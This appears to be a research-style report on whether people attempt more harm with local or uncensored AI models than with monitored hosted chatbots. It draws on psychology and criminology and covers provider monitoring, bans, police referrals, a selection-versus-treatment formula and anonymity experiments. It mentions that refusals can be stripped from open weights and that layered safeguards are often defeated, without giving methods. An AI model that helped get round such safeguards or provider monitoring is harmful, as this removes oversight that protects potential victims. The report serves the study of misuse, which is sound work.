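# Anonymity, disinhibition and the misuse of privately run AI models

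## What changes when nobody else can see the prompts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text or code in reply to a typed request, called a prompt. Most people use one through a company's website or app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, which sends their prompts to computers the company controls. Others download a model and run it on their own machine, where its developer can't see what they type. There is little direct evidence on whether people who run a model privately try to do harm with it more often than people on monitored services, or on whether privacy would cause any such difference or just attract people who already meant harm. Psychologists, criminologists and computer scientists have long studied how people behave when nobody can identify or watch them, and their work bears on both questions.

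### Open-weight, local, hosted, uncensored

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the process that produced the model. It also stresses that a company can open a closed model later but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

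A local model is an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio handle most of the setup. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) explains that developers can shrink a large model to fit an ordinary computer by storing each weight less precisely. Once downloaded, the model needs no internet connection. More commonly, people use a hosted service, where the model runs on the provider's computers and the provider can log prompts, refuse requests, suspend accounts and report misuse.

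An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Tse and colleagues say that people can remove refusals from open weights, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such safeguards "relatively easy to remove".

Whether a model runs locally is separate from whether it is uncensored. A local model still refuses many requests if it is used as its developer released it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a company, Venice.ai, that sells access to uncensored models over the internet, so its customers avoid the refusals but still depend on someone else's servers.

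People want privacy for very different reasons. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home. One member used a model in therapy work and kept it local to protect patients. By contrast, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how to blow up a building in the United States.

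### What a hosted provider can see and do

Someone who asks a hosted chatbot for help with a crime usually does so from an account. The account may carry a false name, but it links the person's conversations to one another and often to an email address or payment card. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company can extend a ban to the user's other accounts and tries to stop the same person from opening new ones.

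The next checks apply to the prompt. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the automated tools that scan for harmful content. They include classifiers, which sort content by type, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. The company has also trained the model to refuse certain requests. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes developers layering several safeguards, but reports that sophisticated attackers given ten tries still got through about half the time.

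Sokhansanj points out that a central platform can record every prompt and reply, which is one reason lawyers hesitate to put client matters into one. In the United States, authorities may also use a search warrant to request a user's content, as Anthropic notes. OpenAI received 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 cases. The number of requests rose to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

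When the automated tools flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context and decide whether it breaks the rules. The penalty may be a warning, a restriction or a ban. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that since November 2026 ChatGPT has shown a warning screen to users who seek sexualised material about children and suspended them for 24 hours, with permanent removal possible for repeat offenders. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). Because the company also bans accounts for breaking its commercial terms or its rules on supported regions, the total doesn't show how many people attempted harm.

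The last step is a report to the authorities. Providers in the United States report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which reviews these reports and passes them to the police. OpenAI, which filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, says a report may contain information about the user as well as the material itself. Several reports can concern the same person.

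OpenAI tells the police when it judges that a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to others. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no number of users or conversations for comparison. Outsiders therefore cannot work out a user's chance of being referred. After one tip from OpenAI, Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days on the accusation that he had discussed plans to kill his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

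A company can ban a user's account without reporting it to the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologising to the people of Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town that had suffered a violent attack, for not alerting the police to an account the company had banned.

### What local use removes

Someone who switches from such a service to a local model loses up to five things at once:

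1. Identifiability. There is no account, so no provider can connect a prompt with a person.
2. Observation. No classifier or reviewer at a company sees the prompt. Once the weights are out, as Tse and colleagues put it, developers can neither observe nor trace what people do with them.
3. The risk of sanction. No company can suspend the user or file a report. The criminal law still applies, but the police would have to learn of the act by some other route.
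4. Refusal by the model. This goes only if the model is an uncensored one, or if the user finds a wording that gets past its training.
5. Any audience. Nobody reads the exchange, approves of it or takes offence.

Anonymity is easy to confuse with unobservability. An act is anonymous when others may see it but cannot tell who did it, and unobservable when nobody else knows it took place. Research on anonymity has mostly varied how identifiable people are. A person who posts an insult under a nickname still has readers, and usually a moderator who can delete the post or close the account.

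| Setting | Who can name the person | Who can see the act | Likely sanction | Refusal | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post under a real name | Everyone | Readers | Social and formal | None | Readers |
| Forum post under a nickname | The site, perhaps | Readers | Deletion or a ban | None | Readers |
| Hosted chatbot | The provider, often | The provider | Suspension, sometimes a report | Often | At most a reviewer |
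| Local model as released | Nobody, normally | Nobody, normally | Remote | Often | None |
| Local uncensored model | Nobody, normally | Nobody, normally | Remote | Seldom | None |

A typical study of anonymity compares people who post under their names with people who post under nicknames. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for an uncensored local model never had readers and may already have used a false name. That person mainly escapes the provider's logs, penalties and refusals. Findings about anonymity therefore do not carry over directly, and it is unclear whether they would overstate or understate the effect of the switch. Escaping both observation and punishment might change behaviour more than hiding one's name does. But much online abuse needs a target, and a local prompt reaches no one; theories of online behaviour differ on how much that matters. Studies of accountability, the expectation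 that one may have to answer to someone for one's actions, are more relevant because local use lowers that expectation in several ways.

Running a model locally does not make prompts confidential, either. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) planted unique markers in prompts and recovered them from the computer's memory after the model had answered. They also found that consumer applications wrote prompts to disk as plain text. Some local servers are open to the whole internet. An investigator who has the machine might find a good deal. But what people dare to type presumably depends on who they think is watching, and few users will have checked what their software leaves behind.

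### Attempts, successes and harm

An attempt is a request that someone makes with the aim of doing something harmful, even if the model doesn't help or no harm follows. Lee and colleagues found forum members using uncensored models to write horror stories. A novelist's gruesome question is not an attempt, even if a poisoner might type the same words. Software can sort prompts only by their words, so any count of attempts is partly a guess about people's purposes.

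Attempts to misuse a model can fail, or succeed without doing much harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts that used the model to promote a fake think tank but seem to have reached only small audiences. Sophia (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes a dating scam with real victims, which used ChatGPT to write its advertisements and probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month.

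All of these people used a hosted service, monitoring and all.

Moving to a local model can change attempts, successes and harm by different amounts, and even in opposite directions. An uncensored model refuses less, so more attempts may succeed even if the number of attempts stays the same. But a model small enough for a home computer may give worse help than the best hosted ones, which would limit the harm. Refusals also complicate the counting. If a hosted model refuses a request, the user may rephrase it nine times, making ten requests in pursuit of one goal, while an uncensored model might answer the first. Anyone comparing rates has to count the same thing in both settings, whether requests, goals or people.

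### How to count a rise

Suppose a survey found that people who run models locally attempted harmful things fifteen times as often as the average user. This could be a treatment effect, where moving to an unmonitored setting changed what people did, or a selection effect, where the people who moved were already inclined to misuse models.

*PrivacySIM* (2026) raises the same puzzle in a harmless form. It uses survey answers from 277 chatbot users about how often they share personal data with a model. Those who ran their own models reported sharing more in most categories. Comparing the two groups cannot show whether a greater sense of control led them to share more, or whether people with personal matters to discuss had chosen local models for that reason.

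A little algebra keeps the two effects apart. Take N people who all start on hosted services and make an average of *a* attempts each per month, for a total of N × *a*. A share of them then moves to local models. Let

- m be the share of users who move,
- S be the movers' attempt rate before the move, divided by the average rate of all users at that time, and
- T be the factor by which moving changes the movers' rate.

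Before the move, the movers make m × N × S × *a* attempts a month. Afterwards they make T times as many. If everybody else carries on as before, the total grows by m × N × S × *a* × (T − 1). Dividing by the original total, N × *a*, leaves

rise in total attempts = m × S × (T − 1).

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 users together make 100 attempts a month, and 200 of them (m = 0.02) move to local models. Those 200 had been attempting at five times the average rate (S = 5), so they made 10 of the 100 attempts. Moving triples their rate (T = 3), so they now make 30. The total rises from 100 to 120, a 20% increase, which matches the formula (0.02 × 5 × 2 = 0.20). The local users now attempt at 5 × 3 = 15 times the original average.

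If instead the move has no effect on anyone (T = 1), and the movers were already making attempts at fifteen times the average rate (S = 15), they make 30 attempts a month both before and after. Local users' rate is again fifteen times the original average, but the total number of attempts is unchanged. This is displacement, in which attempts move from one tool to another.

Changing the comparison group does not solve the survey's problem. In the first case, local users attempt misuse about 16 times as often as people still on hosted services. A population with T = 1 and S = 12.5 would show exactly the same ratio, again with no rise in attempts.

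Under the formula, the total can also rise by at most T − 1, because the movers cannot have made more than all of the earlier attempts, so m × S is at most 1.

T describes the movers as a group, and it covers the effects of everything the move took away, not just the effect of anonymity. Someone who never dared to ask on a monitored service but does so in private has no individual ratio, because their earlier rate was zero, though their new attempts still count towards T. Such people lower S and raise T. Committed offenders who ignored the monitoring raise S and pull T towards 1. T could fall below 1 if enough people stopped repeating refused requests or lost interest without anyone to provoke. For people who keep using both kinds of tool, the rate after the move has to include their attempts on both. The formula leaves out newcomers who had never used a hosted service, so their attempts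 are additional.

Hosted providers' own records would be a poor measure of changes in total misuse. In the first invented case, attempts on hosted services fall from 100 to 90 while the true total rises to 120. In the second, they fall from 100 to 70 while the total stays the same. A provider that looked only at its own logs would see misuse decline in both cases, with the larger decline in the case where the total had not changed.

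## What the theories predict for a person alone with a machine

The formula for a rise in attempts needs a value for T, the factor by which people's attempt rate changes when they move to a local model. For now, the best guide to T is a group of theories about why people restrain themselves and when they stop doing so. These theories were developed to explain the behavior of crowds, chat room users and burglars, so it takes some work to see what they imply for one person typing to a program. This section compares the same person using a hosted chatbot through an account and using an uncensored model on their own computer.

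### Deindividuation needs a crowd

In 1952 Festinger and colleagues coined the term de-individuation for a state in which members of a group stop paying attention to one another as individuals and feel that nobody is singling them out. They argued that this weakens people's inner restraints, so they do things they would normally hold back from. People enjoy the release, which makes the group more attractive to them.

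*Deindividuation* (Vilanova, Beria and colleagues, 2017) describes how the psychologist Philip Zimbardo turned this idea into a longer causal chain in 1969. The chain starts with conditions such as anonymity, shared responsibility, a large group, excitement and too much noise or light. People then watch themselves less and worry less about what others think. They act on impulse, the act itself spurs them on, and they stop adjusting their behaviour to the person in front of them.

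Few of these conditions hold when someone types a prompt at home. The user is anonymous, but there is no group, nobody to share the blame and usually no great excitement. One of Zimbardo's own experiments even found the opposite effect, with hooded soldiers in separate cabins giving a stranger shorter electric shocks than soldiers who went by name. He concluded that the hoods had made the men feel isolated and self-conscious. Someone at their own desk presumably feels neither, so the experiment is weak evidence that privacy would reduce misuse, but it suggests that anonymity without a group doesn't have the disinhibiting effect the theory depends on.

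Zimbardo also used "anonymity" in a different sense, to mean being a stranger in a big city, even in plain view of others. In *A Social-Psychological Analysis of Vandalism* (1970), he inferred that the anonymity of New York had released the inhibitions of people who stripped a car he had abandoned there. Passers-by nearly always watched them, and some stopped to chat.

Later researchers separated two processes that the early theory had treated as one. According to Vilanova and colleagues, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers argued in 1982 that loud music or an absorbing group task can draw people's attention away from themselves, so that they lose awareness of their own standards. People may instead notice that nobody will hold them responsible and deliberately decide that the act is worth it. Prentice-Dunn and Rogers counted only the loss of self-awareness as deindividuation.

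A person can make a clear-headed decision to misuse a model without being in a crowd, so this explanation could easily apply to a local user, but it belongs to deterrence theory. The rest of deindividuation theory predicts a T close to 1, because a long, absorbing session might make someone lose self-awareness just as easily on a hosted chatbot as on a local model.

### Taking a group's norms home

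The SIDE model, which Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears and Tom Postmes set out in 1995, grew out of a critique of deindividuation theory. According to Spears and Postmes in *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online*, everyone has a personal identity and several group identities, such as student, fan or Dutch citizen. When people cannot see what makes one another different and a group identity is already on their minds, they think of themselves more as members of that group and follow its norms more closely. On this account, anonymity makes behaviour more regulated, and whether that behaviour is cruel or kind depends on the group's norms.

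A group can influence people even when they are physically apart from it. In an early experiment, students in separate rooms moved towards their group's views when the researchers had stressed their group membership, and away from those views when the researchers had stressed their individual personalities. This theory could therefore still apply to someone who is alone, whereas being alone more or less rules out deindividuation.

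Under the SIDE model, a local user would attempt more harm only if they identified with a community, had it in mind while typing, and believed it approved of the act. A regular on a forum for uncensored models might well meet the first two conditions, but the third is more doubtful, because believing that software should not refuse adults is very different from believing that adults should build bombs. The model therefore suggests that members of such a forum would ask for more of what hosted models refuse, but would not attempt more harm. Someone who came to an uncensored model from a pro-ISIS chat room would be following very different norms.

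Anonymity probably does not make people conform much more to group norms. Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, pooled 13 articles and found a small average effect of 0.16. The average was 0.33 where people could not see one another, but the evidence did not show a reliable effect of physical isolation, the condition most like sitting at home. The average was also larger in studies where people knew of a rival group (0.22) than in those without one (0.10), so users who see AI companies as opponents might conform more than users who just like tinkering. These figures measure conformity, usually in discussions, and can't be used to estimate how often people make criminal requests.

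The model also covers strategic behaviour, which depends on who can identify the person acting. When a powerful outsider can identify them, people hold back from acts that their own group accepts but the outsider would punish. Spears and Postmes describe studies of students facing university staff. Students endorsed acts that both groups tolerated, such as missing the odd lecture, whether or not staff could identify them. They never endorsed cheating in an exam, which both groups rejected. Anonymity made a difference only for acts that students accepted and staff did not, such as copying from another student's essay.

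If an AI company takes the place of the staff, the prediction for local use is fairly precise. Horror fiction that breaks no rules should stay level. Explicit stories and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards for fun should become more common if the user's community accepts them and the provider punishes them. Planning a poisoning should not become more common unless the community accepts that too. Forbidden prompts could therefore increase a lot with almost no increase in attempts to harm people.

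A person who runs a model privately is hidden from other people as well as from the provider. Douglas and McGarty, in *Another SIDE of CMC*, found that opponents of white-power groups wrote about an anonymous member in more stereotyped terms when fellow opponents could identify the writers, partly because the writers felt an obligation to their own side. Klein, Spears and Reicher, in *Social Identity Performance*, argue that people display a group's norms in public to strengthen an identity or to win others over. A prompt that nobody else reads serves neither purpose, but it could if the user planned to post the answer on a forum. Group norms should therefore influence prompts more among people who share their results than among people who keep them private.

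A weakness of the SIDE model is that almost any result can seem to fit it after the fact. AURA Lab's *Social Identity Model of Deindividuation Effects (SIDE)* notes that researchers have to separately measure which identity is on people's minds, not infer it from what they did. In a study of local models, researchers would have to ask users which communities they identify with, and what those communities approve of, before looking at their prompts.

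### Suler's six factors when the other party is a program

In *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, Suler (2004) asked why people confide more and abuse others more online than face to face. He listed six factors that can amplify one another. All of them concern dealing with other people through a screen, so some may not apply when the other party is a program. Others may apply equally to hosted and local chatbots, in which case they cannot explain a difference in how people use the two.

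Dissociative anonymity is the ability of people to separate what they do online from the rest of their lives, even to the point of feeling that someone else did it. A local model makes this separation easy, though a hosted account under a false name also allows some of it.

Suler's second factor is invisibility. People who type to one another feel freer because they see no frowns or bored looks. A chatbot shows no such reactions whether it runs on a company's servers or the user's own computer. But Suler also includes people who visit a website unnoticed by anyone except those who run it. Running a model locally increases this second kind of invisibility, because there is no outside operator to notice the user.

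Asynchronicity, the delay before a reply, lets someone post an insult on a message board and leave before anyone reacts. It hardly applies to a chatbot, which answers within seconds, although its answer cannot convey a real person's hurt.

Suler uses the term "solipsistic introjection" for imagining a voice and character for the other party, until the exchange feels like talking to oneself. This effect could be strong with a program, since no real person is there to contradict the imagined one. It should be about as strong with ChatGPT as with a model running on a laptop.

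Dissociative imagination is a better candidate. Some people treat what happens online as a game whose rules end when they switch off the computer. An uncensored model can stay in character where a hosted one might break off to refuse, so the user can keep believing that the exchange is only fiction. Often it is, so this factor should raise the number of alarming prompts much more than the number of attempts. It would add attempts when people use a story as cover for a real plan, or drift from storytelling into planning.

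The last factor, minimisation of authority, probably changes most. People hold back in front of an authority for fear of disapproval or punishment, and Suler argues that they do so less online, where signs of rank are missing. Hosted chatbots restore some authority through refusals, warnings and suspensions. With a local uncensored model, only the user is in charge.

Suler's account is hard to test as a whole because he gave no weights for the six factors and expected their effect to vary greatly with personality, from small changes in some people to dramatic ones in others. Wen and Miura (2025), in *Online disinhibition is not a master key*, add that it is circular to call disinhibition benign or toxic based on what people do and then use it to explain what they did.

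They propose instead that a person's motives determine what they want to do, and that disinhibition affects only how readily they act on those motives, so it has no effect where there is no motive. In one of their experiments, people who felt more disinhibited were more likely to "like" an extreme post, except among those who disliked the post. Applied to local models, their account predicts no change in people who have no wish to harm anyone, and little change in people who already acted on such a wish under monitoring. The rise in misuse would come from people who had the motive but held back when they were monitored.

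Voggeser, Singh and Göritz (2018), in *Self-control in Online Discussions*, suggest that some people fail to show restraint online because they don't notice that the situation calls for it, while others don't intend to behave well or can't stop themselves. The small signals that would remind people face to face are missing online. A refusal from a hosted model is a blunt signal of this kind, and it might stop a person who had half-seriously asked how to get into an ex-partner's phone. An uncensored model would answer without giving that reminder.

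### The chance of getting caught

Deterrence theory treats an offence as a choice in which people weigh what they might gain against what it might cost them. In its simplest form, someone makes an attempt if

g > p × L,

where g is the gain they expect, p is the chance they see of getting caught, and L is what they would lose if that happened.

Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from several reviews of the research, including his own of 2013, that the certainty of apprehension (p) deters people more than the severity of what follows (L), although in theory doubling either should have the same effect. One possible reason is that disgrace and lost standing begin with the arrest, whatever the sentence. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), based on Nagin's work, likewise calls certainty a vastly more powerful deterrent than punishment.

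A local user who believes that nobody can see the prompts puts p close to zero. A long prison sentence then adds almost no deterrence, so the theory clearly predicts more attempts.

The size of the increase depends on how far p has fallen, and p may not have been high to begin with. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, cites an estimate by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster that risks below about 30% have little or no effect on behaviour. If users of hosted models think there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will act on a prompt, reducing that chance to zero might change nothing. OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals to the police in a quarter, so for most forbidden prompts the real chance of a referral is presumably far below 30%, and a refusal or a ban is much more likely.

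People respond to the risk they perceive, though, and Tyler notes that they generally overestimate it. The overestimate can fade with experience. When the authorities publicised a crackdown on drunk driving, offences fell, then returned to their old level as drivers learned how seldom anyone got caught. Similarly, someone who has broken a hosted model's rules ten times without consequence may be no more deterred than someone running a model locally. The difference between hosted and local users should be larger among new users and people who have just read about an arrest.

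Even where deterrence works, its effects are usually modest. In one study of drug laws that Tyler cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. Nagin describes research on young men in the United States who, once they were old enough to be tried in adult courts, thought jail for car theft was 5.2 percentage points more likely. The research found no convincing change in the offending they reported. But Nagin also describes a trial in which the near-certain prospect of a short spell in jail persuaded many people to pay overdue fines. The penalty has to be unpleasant, but it need not be severe if it is certain.

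This implies that the rare police referral may do less to restrain users of hosted chatbots than the quick and fairly predictable loss of an account, at least among people who value the account and cannot easily open another. If so, much of the deterrence that local use removes is the risk of losing an account.

The effect of privacy should also vary with the kind of harm. Tyler reports that deterrence works better on crimes committed for money than on those committed in anger, and that weighing advantages against disadvantages is seldom central to terrorism. Fraudsters should therefore respond more to privacy than people acting in anger or for a violent cause. Someone planning an attack might still choose a local model so that nobody interrupts the plan, but that is a selection effect.

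### When nobody could ever know

If the risk of getting caught were all that held people back, nearly everyone with something to gain would try to misuse a private uncensored model. Few people would expect that of their friends. One explanation for why people would hold back is that they care about how others see them and how they see themselves.

Social image matters only if someone might find out. Nagin notes that censure by friends and family can hurt a person far more than the official penalty. Friends do not normally see chats on a hosted service, so the risk of censure there comes mainly from an arrest, a leak or a shared computer. A local model removes some of that risk, though it may remove none for someone whose family uses the same laptop.

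Self-image does not depend on discovery. According to a theory that Vilanova and colleagues trace to Duval and Wicklund in 1972, people whose attention is on themselves compare what they are doing with their own standards and feel bad if they fall short. Students who faced a mirror and heard their own recorded voice, for instance, cheated far less than students who did not (7% against 71%). A cost like this goes with the user from one machine to another. Adding it to the calculation gives

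g > (p × L) + k,

where k is the discomfort of doing something one believes to be wrong.

In an invented example, three people using a hosted service each believe they have a 40% chance (p) of losing something worth 25 (L), so their expected loss, p × L, is 10. On a local model, their expected loss is zero.

- Ana expects to gain 8 and has a k of 20. She makes no attempt in either setting.
- Ben expects to gain 8 and has a k of 2. He holds back on the hosted service, where the total cost is 12, and makes the attempt on the local model, where it is 2.
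- Carl expects to gain 30 and has a k of 5. He makes the attempt in both.

Only Ben's behaviour changes. The size of the treatment effect depends on how many people are like him, and the theory cannot predict that number. For grave harms, k is presumably so high for most people that few are like Ben. Many more may be like him when it comes to cheating on coursework or writing a fake review.

Tyler's work on why people obey the law supports a large role for k. He reports that people who think an authority is entitled to make rules feel a duty to follow them, and that this duty influences compliance more than fear of punishment does. Whether people think an authority has this right depends largely on whether it seems to act fairly. A user who finds a chatbot's refusals arbitrary may feel no duty to follow the company's rules, and would drop them on leaving the service, but can still believe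 that killing people is wrong. This predicts that people who move to a local model will break more company rules, but that the increase in harm will be much smaller. The strategic side of the SIDE model predicts the same for a different reason.

However, people who tell themselves that they are only testing the model, or that the answer is in any library, can ask for something dangerous without feeling like dangerous people. A refusal makes such excuses a little harder to sustain. Heavy monitoring might also weaken conscience. Tyler cites *A Fine is a Price*, by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, to support the idea that penalties can displace moral motives. Someone used to thinking "I'd be banned for that" may have less reason to hold back once no ban is possible. Tyler adds that authorities may avoid this effect if they enforce their rules through fair procedures.

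### Small obstacles

Theories of situational opportunity start with the circumstances of an act rather than the character of the person. A thief could cut through a cheap bicycle lock in a minute, yet the lock still stops people who would have ridden off on an unlocked bicycle. They wanted it, but not very much. If e stands for the effort an attempt takes, the condition becomes

g > (p × L) + k + e.

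A small rise in e is enough to stop people whose gain only just outweighs the other deterrents, but it makes no difference to determined people.

Moving to a local model first raises e and then lowers it. The user has to find out that uncensored models exist, choose one, download it and have a computer that can run it. Someone angry at a colleague will usually calm down before doing all that. Because these steps filter out people with weak motives, selection would again make those who install an uncensored model to do harm look much worse than average.

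Once an uncensored model is installed, there are no refusals to work around, so e falls. g rises, because people expect to gain more from asking when they don't expect a refusal. Asking an angry or idle question is therefore easiest for people who already have such a model for a harmless reason, such as writing fiction. They could attempt misuse more often even though they didn't choose the model for that purpose.

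Poor answers from a small model, by contrast, lower the expected gain, and a user who notices them may give up or go back to the hosted service.

As installation gets easier, more people should move to local models, raising m, and the newcomers should be closer to average, lowering S. T might also rise if ready access matters more than motive. A survey taken when local models were a hobby for enthusiasts would then be a poor guide to what happens when they come with every laptop.

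This is the least developed of the theories. In a review for economists, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin (2013) listed a theory of criminal opportunities among the things that researchers still needed to develop and test. The theory also doesn't specify how small an obstacle can be and still have an effect, so it is unclear whether a refusal would matter when a user can get past it by rewording the request.

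### The predictions side by side

This table shows the size of the treatment effect on attempts. The sizes are inferred from the mechanisms, since none of the theorists estimated them for local models.

| Theory | Predicted direction | Predicted size for a lone user | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deindividuation | No change, perhaps a slight fall | Close to zero (T near 1) | A large, impulsive rise among isolated users who have no group in mind |
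| SIDE model, group norms | Up or down, depending on the user's community | Small on average, larger for strong identifiers | The same change in users whose communities approve of the act and users whose communities condemn it |
| SIDE model, powerful outsiders | Up for acts that the community accepts and the provider punishes | Moderate for forbidden prompts, small for serious harm | An equal rise in acts that the community also condemns |
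| Online disinhibition | Up | Small for most people, larger for those who had a motive and held back | No change when a model stops refusing and warning, or an equal rise in people with no motive |
| Deterrence | Up | Small if users already thought the risk was low, larger for profitable crimes | No larger rise in users who had expected to get caught than in users who had not |
| Social image | Up | Small, because friends seldom see hosted chats either | The same behaviour whether or not friends could find out |
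| Self-image | No change | Close to zero for grave harms, larger where excuses come easily | Widespread serious attempts as soon as people feel sure that nobody can know |
| Situational opportunity | Down during installation, up afterwards | Small for determined people, possibly large for casual attempts | No change in casual attempts when someone adds or removes a small obstacle |

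## Laboratory experiments on anonymity

When researchers assign anonymity at random, people who are inclined to do harm can't choose it for themselves. Any difference between anonymous and identifiable participants is then a treatment effect, so these experiments are the most direct evidence about T. However, most of them put people in groups or pairs, and the misbehaviour is usually minor or make-believe, such as taking sweets, insulting a stranger or giving fake electric shocks.

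### Sweets and coins on Halloween

One field experiment included people who were alone and thought nobody could see them. Diener, Beaman and colleagues (1976), in *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*, observed 1,352 children who called at 27 homes in Seattle. A woman greeted the children, told each of them to take one sweet and said she had to return to work in another room. She left them with a large bowl of sweets and, two feet away, a bowl of pennies and nickels. An observer watched through a peephole in a decorative backdrop. Taking extra sweets or any money counted as stealing.

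At some homes the woman asked each child's name and address and repeated the answers to make it obvious that she knew them. At others she asked nothing, and the children were strangers to her because she didn't live in the house. In other conditions she told groups that she would hold the smallest child responsible for any missing sweets. The researchers assigned homes to conditions at random, but the children chose whether to come alone or with friends.

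In all, 416 children stole, and about a third of them took money. The main analysis covered 1,039 children, excluding those who came with a parent and those who came in groups so large that the woman stayed in the room.

| Situation | Children | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, identified | 40 | 7.5% |
| Alone, anonymous | 42 | 21.4% |
| Group, all identified | 384 | 20.8% |
| Group, all anonymous | 297 | 57.2% |
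| Group, all identified, smallest child responsible | 57 | 10.5% |
| Group, only the smallest child identified and responsible | 139 | 27.3% |
| Group, all anonymous, smallest child responsible | 80 | 80.0% |

Among children in groups, anonymity raised the rate of stealing from 20.8% to 57.2%. Children did copy one another, and in 83% of the anonymous groups where the first child stole, at least one other child did too. But copying can't explain the whole increase, because the first child had nobody to copy and still stole 57.7% of the time.

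Someone running a local model is alone, so they most closely resemble the anonymous child who came without friends. A person with a hosted account is more like the child who came alone but gave a name and address. As far as both children knew, nobody was watching them, but the woman could have worked out later that the child who gave a name had taken too much from the bowl.

The comparison between these children rests on very few thefts: 3 among the 40 identified children and 9 among the 42 anonymous ones. The difference is 13.9 percentage points, with a standard error of

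√(0.075 × 0.925 / 40 + 0.214 × 0.786 / 42) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 points.

A rough 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from −1 to +29 points. It includes zero, and the researchers' own test also found no significant difference. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because this calculation treats every child as independent, while the researchers randomised whole homes. They would have needed nearly 100 lone children in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

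Among children on their own, anonymous ones stole 2.9 times as often as identified ones. The rough interval runs from 0.8 to 10, so the data fit anything from a slight fall in stealing to a tenfold rise.

Anonymity multiplied the rate of stealing by 2.75 in groups, almost the same ratio as for those who were alone, so the experiment gives little reason to think that T is smaller for someone who is alone. Diener and colleagues concluded that anonymity has a much larger effect in groups, which is true in percentage points, since the rate rose by 36 points in groups and by 14 among those who were alone.

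Diener and colleagues suggest that anonymity may release some bad behaviour just by reducing the fear of getting caught, without changing a person's state of mind. Some of the other results fit this. When the woman identified only the smallest child and held that child responsible, far fewer children stole than in fully anonymous groups, perhaps because they didn't want to get a friend into trouble. When she held a child responsible without knowing who the child was, 80% stole. The researchers think this may have made the children realise she couldn't catch anyone. A warning that nobody can enforce might therefore be worse than no warning, although this result comes from only 80 children, who were in groups and could copy one another.

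### Electric shocks

Zimbardo's experiments are the usual evidence that anonymity makes people cruel. *A Situationist Perspective on the Psychology of Evil* (Zimbardo, 2004) describes his experiment in which women students, in groups of four, gave what they thought were painful shocks to two other women. Half of the students had their appearance concealed and went by numbers, while the others went by name. The anonymous students gave twice as much shock as the named ones. Over 20 trials, they increased the shocks to both victims, whereas the named students gave less shock to the victim they had found pleasant.

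Anonymity made people less aggressive when they were tested alone, as the hooded soldiers were. Diener and colleagues describe the same result in women. They also point out that Zimbardo tested groups and individuals in separate experiments, so nobody can directly compare the aggression of people in groups with that of people alone.

The soldiers' result is a poor guide to what people do with a local model. According to Vilanova and colleagues, each man could see the other members of his group on a closed-circuit television, so he wasn't alone in the way a person at home is. More importantly, the researchers told all the soldiers, hooded or not, that nobody would know how long a shock each of them gave. The hoods hid names and faces but didn't change the soldiers' chance of having to answer for the shocks, and that chance is mainly what moving to a local model changes.

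Prentice-Dunn and Rogers varied accountability in a 1982 experiment. According to Vilanova and colleagues, they told some of their 48 male students that the researchers could monitor each student's shocks and would discuss them with him afterwards, and that he would meet the person he had shocked. They told the others that nobody would record their shocks and that they wouldn't meet the recipient. The second group gave stronger shocks. This supports deterrence theory, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the missing record, because the experiment removed the record and the meeting together.

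In all of these experiments, a researcher had asked for the shocks and given a respectable reason for them. Zimbardo concludes that anonymity creates the potential for evil acts "if the situation gives permission for violence". He cites a Halloween party at which Scott Fraser had schoolchildren play games without costumes, then in costumes, then without them again. Aggression more than doubled when the children put on the costumes and fell below its starting level when they took them off. But half of the games required physical confrontation, and all the children went through the same sequence, so the excitement of dressing up could explain part of the rise.

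A costume can also suggest how to behave. Johnson and Downing dressed students either as nurses or in robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan, and Huang and Li report that those dressed as nurses gave fewer shocks. Johnson and Downing concluded that anonymous people respond more to cues about what a situation calls for, whether kind or cruel. An uncensored model's lack of refusals is a sort of permission, but the user has no scientist assuring them that hurting someone is part of the task.

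### What 60 studies have in common

Postmes and Spears (1998) pooled 60 studies in *Deindividuation and Antinormative Behavior* to test whether deindividuation makes people break society's general rules. They found little support for this, or for the existence of a deindividuated state. The norms of the particular situation explained the results better, and people followed those norms more closely under conditions meant to deindividuate them.

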